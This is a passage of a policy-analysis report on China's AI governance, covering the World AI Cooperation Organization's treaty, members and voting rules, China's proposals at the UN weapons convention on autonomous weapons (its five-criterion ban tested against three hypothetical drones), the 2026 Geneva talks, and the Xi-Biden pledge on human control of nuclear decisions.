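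The language on human control became firmer between 2025 and 2026. Xi described the UN's role in weaker terms than the "main channel" of earlier years, perhaps because he wanted to leave more room for WAICO. But the Chair's Statement from the same conference gives the UN a "central role", so the change in his wording is only weak evidence of a change in policy.

### What "human control" means in Shanghai

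Taken literally, Xi's demand that AI always remain under human control applies to missiles as well as chatbots. A diplomat could quote it to China in a discussion of autonomous weapons, and Chinese officials would find it awkward to reply that he had meant only civilian software. But the quote would not settle much, because Xi did not explain whether a person must approve each action or only be able to stop the system, which is the question that divides governments over weapons.

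The Chinese term "controllability" is also broad. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, writes in DigiChina that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She identifies the keynote as Xi's first known reference to "loss of control" as a risk specific to AI, but thinks it is unclear whether China's leaders share the worry of many AI safety researchers that a system might pursue aims its makers never intended. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, sees a "subtle but meaningful" shift. In her view, Chinese leaders cared less about the safety of the underlying models while those models lagged behind American ones.

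Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) more bluntly interprets human control in China as effectively meaning control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives this some support. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the conference, heard from people close to Chinese regulators that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. He also reports that loss of control is largely absent from the priorities of Chinese AI companies, though some safety institutes are paying it more attention.

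Chatham House's interpretation fits the rules for chatbots better than it fits weapons. The Central Military Commission, not the Cyberspace Administration, commands China's armed forces. If "human control" in Xi's speech refers to the work of civilian regulators, we can infer little from it about what a missile officer may leave to software.

Arcesati also mentions an essay that the party's main theoretical journal published the day before the speech. The essay seems to favour a wider idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power. A military that took this idea seriously would have to worry about officers who defer to a machine's recommendation, even if they formally make every decision. Arcesati does not connect the essay with weapons, though, and neither did Xi.

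### WAICO's members, purposes and powers

WAICO has a stronger legal basis than anything else the conferences have produced, because it is based on a treaty. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China on 16 July. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, but the organisation is outside the UN system.

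AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among the first signatories, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Another eight signed at the end of July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists them as Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November China referred to 38 founding members.

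No major Western democracy has signed the WAICO agreement. According to India's World, an Indian foreign-policy magazine, any Western or strongly Western-aligned country is unlikely to join. Under the agreement, any state may apply, and the Council, WAICO's governing body, approves applications. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who has examined the agreement article by article, thinks some governments will stay away because they already have their own rules, such as the EU's AI Act. Chatham House describes all the founders as Global South countries, a loose use of the term because they include Russia and Serbia.

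Article 2 gives the organisation four purposes: to make human-centred AI available to all, to widen cooperation in a fair and non-discriminatory environment, to narrow the gap in access to AI between countries, and to deal with the technology's risks together. Under Article 3, WAICO is to pursue these by matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, helping with training, supporting open-source software, coordinating national strategies and technical standards, and working with the UN and other organisations.

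Article 3 also limits WAICO's work to the civilian domain, so its members would have to amend their treaty, or interpret it very generously, before the organisation could work on military AI. The conference documents only omit the subject, and a future Chair's Statement could mention autonomous weapons without any rule change if China wanted it to. Without the civilian limit, WAICO could have been a place to discuss nuclear weapons, since at least three of its founders, China, Russia and Pakistan, have them.

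WAICO's civilian mandate applies to the organisation's activities. Magliveras mentions no clause requiring members to keep the models, computing power or skills they obtain through WAICO away from their armed forces. An open model that helps a ministry sort crop data can also help an intelligence unit sort intercepted messages. The mandate therefore does not guarantee that members will use these resources only for civilian purposes, and WAICO seems to have no means of checking.

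The institution formally has two bodies, a Council in which members take decisions and a Secretariat, though the Council may create subsidiary bodies. Two-thirds of the members must be present for the Council to meet validly. It must first try to reach consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. With the original 29 members, at least 20 would have to attend, and if all 20 voted, 14 could carry a decision. Magliveras puts the number at 13, which is just short of two-thirds. With 38 members, the figures would be 26 and 18.

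Magliveras reports no Chinese veto, so the other members could in principle outvote China, though it is less clear what they could make China do. He thinks WAICO might eventually adopt binding principles and guidelines, but the functions he lists are mostly coordinating, sharing and promoting, and he describes no power to inspect or punish members. Even if the Council acquired such powers, they would not extend to weapons.

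The funding rules also leave room for influence. Members will pay according to a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, the UN's postal agency. The Council may also accept contributions from companies and individuals, provided they do not distort WAICO's purposes. A Chinese AI company could presumably still pay for courses that teach officials to use its products, if the Council approved.

The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress ratified it on 6 November 2026, in a one-sentence decision. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first of the 38 to approve it, so two more were needed. The low threshold lets WAICO start quickly, but Magliveras points out that it could start with only three members. Mchunu (2026), in *China Ratifies Its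 New World AI Cooperation Organization*, quotes Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as promising that WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and training in the Global South.

### A public good or a rival?

Chinese officials present the Shanghai programme as a public good for countries that might otherwise miss out on AI. There is a reasonable case for this, because many governments have few engineers and little computing power, and Chinese companies offer capable models that anyone can download and adapt. Chatham House notes that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot launched just before the 2026 conference, was much cheaper to run than the leading American models. Costigan argues that China's offer carries weight in countries without advanced AI companies of their own, which is most of the world.

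Caixin Global (2026) reports that Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power, while Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a regional office for WAICO. Guterres praised China's open-source models and said the UN would soon propose a global fund for AI development. These leaders had reason to be polite as guests at China's conference, but their requests were specific enough to suggest real demand.

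Critics see China's AI governance efforts as a bid for power over markets and rules. Patrick Cronin of the Hudson Institute, a conservative Washington think tank, calls the programme a "tech trap" and compares it to the debts that some countries took on under the Belt and Road Initiative. He worries that countries that get their training, standards, models and infrastructure from one supplier will find it hard to leave that supplier. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that the spread of Chinese standards would make exporting easier for Chinese companies and costlier for American ones. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina, regards WAICO as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI.

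*China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) focuses more on political values. Basu expects China to use WAICO to settle a common position among friendly governments and then take it to the UN. He fears this would spread a view of AI governance that favors state control over individual liberty. For instance, Chinese models might censor discussion of the right to protest wherever people use them. But he doubts the plan will fully succeed, because many developing countries also value human rights safeguards and want to deal with several powers at once.

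Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed the institutions China was proposing. The signatures in July made that claim out of date, but they don't refute his wider argument. A country can join an organisation that offers training without adopting China's views on censorship. Few members have had to give anything up yet, and only ratifications, budget contributions and votes on standards will show how committed they are.

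The critics' case is also weaker because the United States isn't offering a neutral alternative. Basu quotes the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, who said at the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack", meaning everything from chips upwards. Both governments want other countries to depend on their technology, and China has also set up an organisation in which its customers can vote.

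Graylin concludes that the critics are right about China's intentions and the supporters are right about what WAICO will do. He compares its agenda with the fund that Guterres proposed and finds that the two closely match on skills, data and affordable computing. He therefore recommends that Western governments seek observer status and take part in technical work on standards. This seems the most sensible reading so far, since a course in Shanghai can be both useful to a Kenyan official and profitable to a Chinese company. But WAICO has little record to judge, so Graylin's claim about what it will do rests on stated plans.

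China itself could undermine the public-good argument. According to Graylin, Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models. Leaders of Chinese AI companies told him they had felt no pressure to stop releasing their models. But if Beijing did restrict the models on security grounds, Xi's complaint about "overstretching" national security would apply to China too, and WAICO would lose much of its appeal.

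### Why military AI stays out

The best-supported explanation is that governments had already separated civilian from military AI before WAICO existed. The UN's 2024 resolutions on AI development, including the one China sponsored, covered only the non-military domain. The same limit applies to the UN's new scientific panel and Global Dialogue. The United Nations' draft *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) of the two bodies states that the resolution does not touch the use of AI "for military purposes". China supports both bodies in its Shanghai documents. WAICO's agreement calls for convergence with the UN process, and a civilian limit keeps the two compatible.

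Keeping arms control talks separate from the Shanghai conferences has practical advantages. Arms control diplomats negotiate in Geneva and New York, while Shanghai brings together industry ministers, company executives and engineers. A company exhibiting delivery robots has little to contribute to a discussion of nuclear launch procedures and may not want to be associated with it.

Leaving weapons out also makes it easier to recruit members. When China first proposed WAICO, an opinion article published by CGTN (2025), China's state-run international broadcaster, recommended that the organisation begin with "non-controversial public goods" such as climate modelling, disaster response and farming. Xi's weather-warning programme closely follows that advice, though it came from a commentator and was not an official explanation. A debate on autonomous weapons would have forced the founders to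 take positions on which they might disagree, and would have brought up Russia's war in Ukraine while the organisation was being set up.

China's dispute with Washington over chips may give its diplomats another good reason to avoid discussing military AI in Shanghai. Washington defends its export controls on security grounds, but if the discussion stays on hospitals, harvests and schools, the controls look like an attempt to hold back poor countries. This motive is inferred from China's interests, and officials may not have planned it that way.

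The civilian limit protects China's armed forces from scrutiny, along with those of the other members, and that may be why China wants it. But China discusses military AI elsewhere, so the limit cannot be a refusal to talk about it at all. TRT World, the Turkish state broadcaster's English-language channel, reported on a Chinese policy document from before WAICO's launch that called for the new organisation, human control over weapons and the prevention of an AI arms race. Chinese officials were evidently willing to cover the organisation and military AI together in a paper of their own, where no other government had to agree to the wording.

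Some people in Shanghai borrowed ideas from arms control. Graylin describes a session on cooperation over advanced AI where participants cited the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which gave the American and Soviet navies common signals and rules to avoid collisions. Under the proposal, countries would share definitions of AI incidents and ways of reporting them, without first having to trust each other or adopt the same laws. Several Chinese contacts also told him, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Both ideas were about AI in general, and neither appears in the Chair's Statement.

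## What limits has China proposed on autonomous weapons and other military AI?

China has proposed banning one type of autonomous weapon, but it defines that type so narrowly that probably no weapon in service would qualify. For the rest of military AI it proposes principles, above all that weapons should stay under human control. The proposed ban appears in a working paper China submitted in 2022 to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty forum in Geneva where governments discuss autonomous weapons and decide by consensus. The principles come from a December 2021 position paper, and Chinese officials have repeated most of them since.

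### The 2021 position paper

Li Song, then China's disarmament ambassador, submitted the position paper to a CCW review conference. It was China's first on military AI and the first of its kind under the convention, as Zhao reported in *Proposal made to limit military use of AI tech* (2021). In the text, posted on its Ministry of Foreign Affairs website, China makes requests of all countries on eight subjects, from strategic security to international cooperation.

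Some of these requests concern a country's aims. China says governments should never use military AI "as a tool to start a war or pursue hegemony". It also opposes using an advantage in AI to undermine another country's sovereignty or territorial security. The UN Charter already forbids wars of aggression, regardless of the weapons used. And since China considers Taiwan part of its own territory, its officials would presumably say that neither request limits the use of AI in a war over the island.

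China's requests about weapons are more practical. It says that relevant weapon systems "must be under human control" and that "efforts must be made to ensure human suspension at any time". Under this wording, countries must keep the weapons under human control but need only try to ensure that humans can suspend them, so a country that tried and failed to build a reliable stop command could claim to have complied.

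China also wants people involved from a weapon's design to its use. It says operators should be trained and governments should create ways to hold people accountable, because humans must remain "the final subject of responsibility". If a drone struck a hospital, for example, the government that launched it would need to be able to identify who was responsible.

China's other requests are vaguer. It wants governments to restrain their own research, avoid "premature use" of technologies that could have serious consequences, and restrict the military use of AI data. It doesn't explain when a technology is mature enough to use or which data it means. It recommends "tiered and categorized regulation", which presumably means stricter rules for more dangerous systems. It also calls for a universal international regime based on broad consensus, but doesn't say whether it should be legally binding.

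### Principles and prohibitions

The table shows what a country would have to do to break each of the main requests in the 2021 paper and later texts. This helps separate China's principles from its prohibitions.

| What China asks | Kind of limit | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Develop and use military AI prudently and responsibly | Principle | Unclear |
| Do not seek absolute military advantage | Principle | Unclear, since any government can call its forces defensive |
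| Never use AI to start a war or pursue hegemony | Prohibition of an aim | A war of aggression, which is already illegal |
| Keep relevant weapon systems under human control | Requirement | Fielding a weapon that nobody controls, though China does not define control |
| Let people suspend a weapon at any time | Requirement, though only an effort in 2021 | Fielding a weapon that nobody can stop |
| Outlaw "unacceptable" autonomous weapons | Proposed prohibition | Once in force, having a weapon that fits China's definition |

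Suspension is the easiest of these to test, because engineers can send the stop command during a trial and see whether the weapon stops. Human control will be harder to test until China defines the term.

All of these are requests to countries in general, China included, and none has created a legal obligation.

### The ethics paper and the white paper

On 16 November 2022, Li Song submitted another position paper to the CCW's members, on the ethics of AI in general. Its demand for human control applies to developers rather than armed forces. It also warns that misuse of AI may violate human rights, a term the later Initiative doesn't use. China Justice Observer's *China Submits Position Paper on Regulating AI's Military Applications* (2022) treats it as a paper on military AI, understandably given where Li presented it.

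The government's November 2025 white paper on arms control returned to weapons, repeating the 2021 paper's demands for human responsibility and human control and adding "all" before "relevant weapons systems". The white paper ranks higher than a Foreign Ministry position paper, so a Chinese official would find these demands harder to disown now than in 2021. But China did not make them any more precise, which is disappointing because AI had improved enormously in those four years and armies had begun using it in combat.

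### "Human-centered" military AI

China calls these principles "human-centered military artificial intelligence". Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, explained the idea in February 2026 at the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña, Spain. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* includes an English version of the ministry's summary. The ministry had earlier advocated a "people-centered approach in military applications of AI".

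Most of the speech restated the 2021 paper. Li Chijiang asked countries to be prudent, give up the "obsession with absolute military advantage", obey international humanitarian law and keep relevant weapon systems under human control. He also called for "agile governance", in which governments balance security controls against technological development and peaceful use, and set different rules for different kinds of system. Such rules could keep up with the technology, but a government could also cite agile governance to delay any fixed limit.

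He also applied "AI for good" to the military, saying that countries should promote military uses of AI that help maintain peace and security. He mentioned China's use of military AI in peacekeeping and humanitarian assistance. Those uses clearly fit the principle, but nearly every government says its missiles and warships help keep the peace, so the principle would hardly stop anyone from building an AI weapon.

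In the speech, Li Chijiang also said that China would advance "military intelligentization", the reorganisation of its armed forces around AI, while refraining from an AI arms race and keeping its policy transparent. These statements are closer to promises than anything in the 2021 paper, because they describe what China itself will do.

These promises are still loose. Countries in an arms race normally describe their own purchases as a response to someone else's, and Li Chijiang tied China's plans to its "objective national security needs". China can be transparent about policy by publishing documents like the white paper, without disclosing which weapons choose their own targets or how often they hit the wrong target. China also declined to endorse the summit's declaration.

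### The Defence Ministry's statement of March 2026

On 11 March 2026, five weeks after the summit, Defence Ministry spokesman Jiang Bin said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control to avoid "technological runaway". According to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), he was answering a question about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted military use of American companies' AI, and that US forces had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran.

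Jiang Bin criticised using AI for military purposes without restriction, using it to violate other countries' sovereignty, letting it "excessively affect war decisions", and "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death". He said these practices would weaken ethical restraints and accountability in war.

Jiang Bin's point about war decisions goes further than the 2021 paper, whose demand for human control covers weapon systems. Software that recommends targets or predicts an enemy's response is not a weapon, but it can affect those decisions. If China took this concern seriously, it would have to ask how much its own commanders rely on such software. Jiang didn't say how much influence would be too much, so nobody could use his remark to judge a particular system.

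Jiang Bin's remark about life and death is poor evidence of a new limit on Chinese weapons. Taken literally, it would rule out any drone that selects and kills a person without an operator's approval, even if the operator could have stopped it. But he was criticising another country in reply to a question, and he made no corresponding promise about China's forces. A spokesman's answer also carries much less authority than a white paper. The remark is still good evidence that the Defence Ministry and the Foreign Ministry use the same language about human control.

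### "Unacceptable" and "acceptable" weapons

*Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which China submitted to the CCW's group of governmental experts that August, contains China's only proposed ban. The paper covers only weapons with "autonomous killing capabilities". China argues that autonomy raises no humanitarian concern if it lies outside the "killing chain", the series of steps that leads to an attack, and gives reconnaissance drones as an example. But two paragraphs later, the paper lists observation as a step in that chain. The exclusion is hard to defend, because a drone that finds people for another weapon to kill is surely part of the chain.

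China proposes that countries prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. It lists five basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon.

The first is lethality, which China defines as "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means". A drone with an explosive warhead would meet this condition, but one that only jams radios would not. China does not say how much payload is sufficient.

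China defines the next criterion, autonomy, as the absence of "human intervention and control during the entire process" of carrying out a task. The word "entire" makes this much stricter than the Pentagon's definition, which concerns only how a weapon selects and attacks targets. A weapon would fall outside China's category if an operator intervened even once during the task.

A weapon counts as unacceptable only if, among other criteria, "once started, there is no way to terminate the operation". A weapon with a working abort command would therefore fall outside the unacceptable class, whether or not an operator ever used the command.

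China calls the fourth characteristic indiscriminate killing, meaning that the device would carry out its mission of killing and maiming "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". This describes a weapon that is not designed to distinguish soldiers from civilians, so it seems to exclude one that is designed to do so but often fails.

The last is evolution, meaning that the weapon would learn by itself through interaction with its surroundings and expand its abilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations". Ordinary machine learning would not meet this criterion, because engineers usually train a weapon's software before a mission and then leave it unchanged. A weapon that learned during a mission would meet it only if its abilities grew beyond what people expected, and China does not specify which people.

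A weapon must have all five characteristics to fall under the proposed ban. China writes that systems "with all of the five characteristics" clearly pose significant humanitarian risks, and that countries could work towards a legal instrument to prohibit "such weapons systems". *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, an analysis from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy, also interprets the proposal as requiring all five.

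The definition is somewhat ambiguous because China says that the characteristics of unacceptable weapons "include but [are] not limited to" these five. This could allow other weapons to be called unacceptable later, or it could allow China to add a sixth condition, which would make the ban even narrower. China admits that the definition is unfinished and encourages more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution.

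China suggests modeling the ban on the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which CCW members adopted in 1995. The protocol outlaws lasers designed to blind people permanently but allows armies to use lasers for other purposes, such as measuring distances and guiding bombs. It is legally binding, so China has been on record since 2022 as open to a binding ban on some autonomous weapons.

China says acceptable autonomous weapons may have "a high degree of autonomy" but must always be under human control, meaning that people can use them safely and reliably, manage them, and suspend them at any time. Their use must also follow the basic principles of international humanitarian law: distinguishing civilians from fighters, avoiding harm to civilians that is excessive for the military gain, and taking precautions.

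This test gives some idea of how much human control China wants, which the 2025 white paper does not specify. A weapon with a high degree of autonomy can hardly need human approval for each attack, so China seems to accept a person "on the loop", who supervises and can step in. That is difficult to reconcile with Jiang Bin's objection to letting algorithms determine life and death. The test also suggests that "human control" in a Chinese statement does not necessarily mean that a human approves every strike.

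For acceptable weapons, China proposes that countries choose measures "based on their own national situation" rather than follow common international rules, and that governments exchange experience through case studies and workshops. So even if other countries adopted the whole proposal, the binding part would cover only weapons with all five characteristics.

### Three weapons under China's criteria

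Three invented weapons show how the criteria work in practice.

One example is a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Suppose it searches for air-defence radars, picks one and dives at it by itself, while an operator watches and can call off the attack. It has a lethal payload but none of the other four characteristics. It would also count as acceptable if the abort command worked and the attack was lawful.

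If an enemy jammed the radio link to a munition in flight, the operator could no longer suspend the attack, and the munition would fail China's test for acceptable weapons. Engineers could program it to crash harmlessly when it lost contact, but then the enemy could defeat it by jamming. Armies therefore have a strong reason to let such weapons continue an attack without contact. China's paper mentions "the confrontation on the modern battlefields" as something for countries to take into account, but does not address this problem.

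Another example is a swarm of forty small drones that spread out over a ten-kilometre square and attack any armoured vehicles they find. The swarm is lethal, and nobody can terminate it because the drones exchange data with each other but have no link to an operator. Whether it is autonomous in China's sense depends on when its task begins. If it begins at launch, no human takes part, but if planning counts, the commander who chose the area and the type of target has already intervened.

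The swarm isn't indiscriminate under China's definition, because it looks for armoured vehicles. If its software sometimes mistook a school bus for a troop carrier, children might die, but the drones would still be choosing targets rather than attacking regardless of target. The software also doesn't change after launch, so the swarm has at most three of the five characteristics and the ban would not apply.

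The last weapon is an armed drone that hunts for missile launchers far beyond radio range, so again nobody can stop it. It keeps retraining its recognition software on what its cameras record. If it only got better at spotting camouflaged launchers, as its designers intended, it would not have evolved beyond expectations. If it learned that fuel lorries often travel with launchers and began attacking lorries, that would probably surprise its designers, and the drone would then have four of the characteristics. It would still escape the ban because it selects its targets, even if it selects them badly.

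| Characteristic | Loitering munition with abort command | Swarm without one | Drone that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | No | Yes, if the task begins at launch | Yes, if the task begins at launch |
| Impossible to terminate | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | No | No | No |
| Evolution | No | No | Yes, if the change surprises people |
| Under the proposed ban? | No | No | No |
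| Passes the test for acceptable weapons? | Yes, while the link works | No | No |

The ban doesn't cover the swarm or the learning drone, but they are not acceptable either. China proposes a legal instrument only for weapons with all five characteristics, and it does not say what should happen to weapons like these. Because China says there are two categories, one could argue that any weapon that fails the test for acceptable ones must be unacceptable. On that reading, China opposes every weapon that people cannot suspend, which would be a serious limit.

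### Is the definition too narrow?

Critics say that China has defined unacceptable weapons so narrowly that a ban would have almost no effect. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a post on an online forum, quotes the objection that the definition sets "an extremely high threshold" for regulation. The post adds that military drones with autonomous targeting already exist and that Turkey has probably used one. The examples above support the objection, since even a drone that chose its own targets, ignored all orders to stop and learned to attack lorries would be outside the ban.

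The requirement that a weapon kill indiscriminately weakens China's proposal the most. International humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so any weapon that met this condition would be illegal to use even without a new treaty. Armies also have little reason to want a weapon that attacks regardless of target and cannot be recalled, since it might well kill their own soldiers.

The forum post also quotes Chinese delegates to the CCW's expert group, who told interviewers that they didn't consider the definition narrow. They said rapid progress could soon make weapons with no human oversight a reality, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. Their argument has some merit, since governments banned blinding lasers before armies had used them widely, and it is usually easier to give up a weapon that nobody depends on yet.

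But the reply covers only part of the definition. Progress in AI may well produce weapons that operate without human oversight, but most will still be designed to hit the right targets, because that makes them useful. These weapons would meet China's condition for autonomy but fall outside the ban. The comparison with lasers also counts against China's approach. The 1995 protocol depends mainly on what a laser was designed to do, and it would have achieved much less if it had banned only lasers that were also unstoppable and capable of learning.

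China gives some better arguments in the 2022 paper. It points out that the CCW's purpose is not to ban all conventional weapons, and that automating one step of an attack does not necessarily make the attack indiscriminate. For example, a missile-defence gun that fires automatically at incoming rockets may save many lives and threaten few civilians. China also warns that a wider discussion would bring more disagreement and make any outcome less likely. This worry is reasonable in a forum where one country can block a decision, although an agreement on a category that contains no weapons would achieve little.

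Other governments have proposed broader limits with the same two-part structure. In 2022, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden suggested that countries outlaw lethal weapons "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*. They would regulate other autonomous weapons to preserve human responsibility and appropriate control. Their ban would apply whether or not a weapon was indiscriminate or kept learning.

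This European ban might not cover the swarm either, because a commander who answers to superiors ordered the launch. The two proposals differ more in how they treat weapons that fall outside a ban. The Europeans wanted countries to commit to regulating these weapons, while China would leave the details to each government.

The draft that experts were discussing in Geneva in 2026 covered more weapons than China's definition. According to ThePrint, it called for "context appropriate human judgment and control" over systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention. This requirement would apply to all three hypothetical weapons, including the loitering munition, because it attacks without waiting for approval. Their owners would have to show that people exercised enough judgment and control for the circumstances, but the draft would not necessarily ban the weapons.

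### The November 2026 conference

The Geneva draft came from a 2023 decision by the CCW's members to have their expert group formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The experts could therefore work on the content without first agreeing whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group's Dutch chair wrote and revised the draft. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries supported negotiating from it, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

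China supported the forum but was cautious about what it should produce. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted that November, called the CCW's role "irreplaceable" and described it as a platform for "agreeing on possible recommendations on options" for autonomous weapons, which is well short of negotiating a treaty.

On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee to ask the CCW to begin negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, and nine countries abstained, as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). China did not vote against the request, but the totals do not show whether it voted in favour, abstained or did not vote.

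The CCW's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 November for a review conference that could set the expert group's next task. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol ready by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish in 2027, after twenty-five days of talks. A protocol would be a binding treaty, like the one on blinding lasers.

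Most countries backed Schialer's plan early in the week, but Russia and the United States wanted weaker language, and any country could block a decision. Løvold describes the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), published by Lex International, an advocacy group that wanted a treaty. Treaty supporters gave up the word "protocol" in stages, and by about two in the morning they had a text proposing to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed by half past three.

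The conference instead agreed on 21 November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. Governments can now start drafting rules but have not decided whether they will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Campaigners were much less positive. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin that year.

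There is little evidence of China's part in this. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) summarises a report by *The Guardian* that China, Iran and European and NATO states expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol. But the same summary lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, so a government could apparently express willingness for a protocol without wanting a binding one.

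Løvold, who follows the drafting closely, blames Russia and the United States and does not mention China, so it seems that China did not lead the opposition. But nobody presented the conference with a binding text that Russia would accept, so China never had to show whether it would agree to rules broader than its own.

China's 2022 paper suggested a legal instrument, and a binding protocol would be consistent with that. The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told AFP that in the next stage governments should work out which weapons international humanitarian law can forbid and which they can only regulate (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). This division resembles China's two categories.

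The effect of a ban on China would depend on how governments define autonomous weapons. If they used China's five characteristics, even a binding ban would probably not affect any Chinese weapons. If they used the wider scope of the Geneva draft, China might have to change how it designs and uses drones that select their own targets. The parties decide by consensus, so China can block the wider version, and countries that consider China's definition worthless can block that one.

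## What has China committed to on AI and nuclear weapons?

China has made one specific commitment on AI and nuclear weapons. In Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed the need to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment is political, not legal, and it doesn't cover most of the steps before that decision. A year later, the UN General Assembly demanded human control over all nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and China abstained.

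### Before the Lima meeting

Britain, France and the United States had already gone further. In July 2022, in a joint paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), they promised to keep people in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. That October, the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review said the United States would keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

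In May 2024, Paul Dean of the US State Department then publicly invited China and Russia to make a similar statement, but US officials said China would not join the pledge. Similar wording appeared in an early version of the US-led Political Declaration and in the Seoul summit's Blueprint for Action, neither of which China endorsed.

China's reluctance was partly about its wider relationship with the United States. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. Chinese diplomats also usually responded to proposals for reducing nuclear risks by saying that the nuclear powers should first promise not to start a nuclear war, and that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut them. On this view, a pledge about AI would leave the main danger in place if the governments making it still reserved the right to strike first. China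 had no obvious objection to the principle itself, since in 2021 it had asked all countries to keep relevant weapon systems under human control.

### What Xi and Biden agreed

The two leaders did not sign a joint statement in Lima, but their governments published separate summaries of the meeting that match on the main point. The White House wrote that the leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear ...". China repeated these words in April 2026 in its national report to the next NPT review conference, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). American and Chinese accounts of a summit often differ, so the shared wording suggests that diplomats negotiated it.

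In both versions, the leaders also supported AI for good and said that countries should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Both phrases echo the Global AI Governance Initiative. China appears to have given the United States a specific sentence about nuclear weapons in exchange for getting its general principles into an American document.

The wording is a little weaker than that of the three-power pledge. Britain, France and the United States wrote that they "will maintain" human control, while Xi and Biden affirmed "the need to" maintain it, which a government can do without promising to meet that need. But each leader was speaking about weapons he controlled, so either government would find it hard to argue that the sentence did not apply to its own forces.

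China's report to the review conference puts the sentence under transparency and confidence-building, in a paragraph about working with other countries on strategic stability, after two joint statements with Russia. The paragraphs on China's own nuclear forces describe its nuclear command as "highly centralized" and list what China is improving, including early warning, command and control, and rapid response, but they mention neither the sentence nor AI. The report therefore records the sentence as something two leaders agreed on, but does not make it a rule for the Chinese military.

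### The decision and the steps around it

The table shows where the Lima sentence requires human control, compared with the 2022 pledge and with resolution 80/23, the General Assembly's demand of December 2025.

| Step | Xi and Biden, 2024 | Britain, France and the US, 2022 | Resolution 80/23, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing a possible attack | No | Only for actions "critical" to informing the decision | Yes |
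| Judging whether it is real | No | Yes | Yes |
| Advising the leader | No | Yes | Yes, if the software is part of NC3 |
| Deciding on nuclear use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sending the order | Only by implication | Yes | Yes |
| Launching and guiding the weapon | Only by implication | Yes, at least for the launch | Unclear, since a missile's own guidance may fall outside NC3 |

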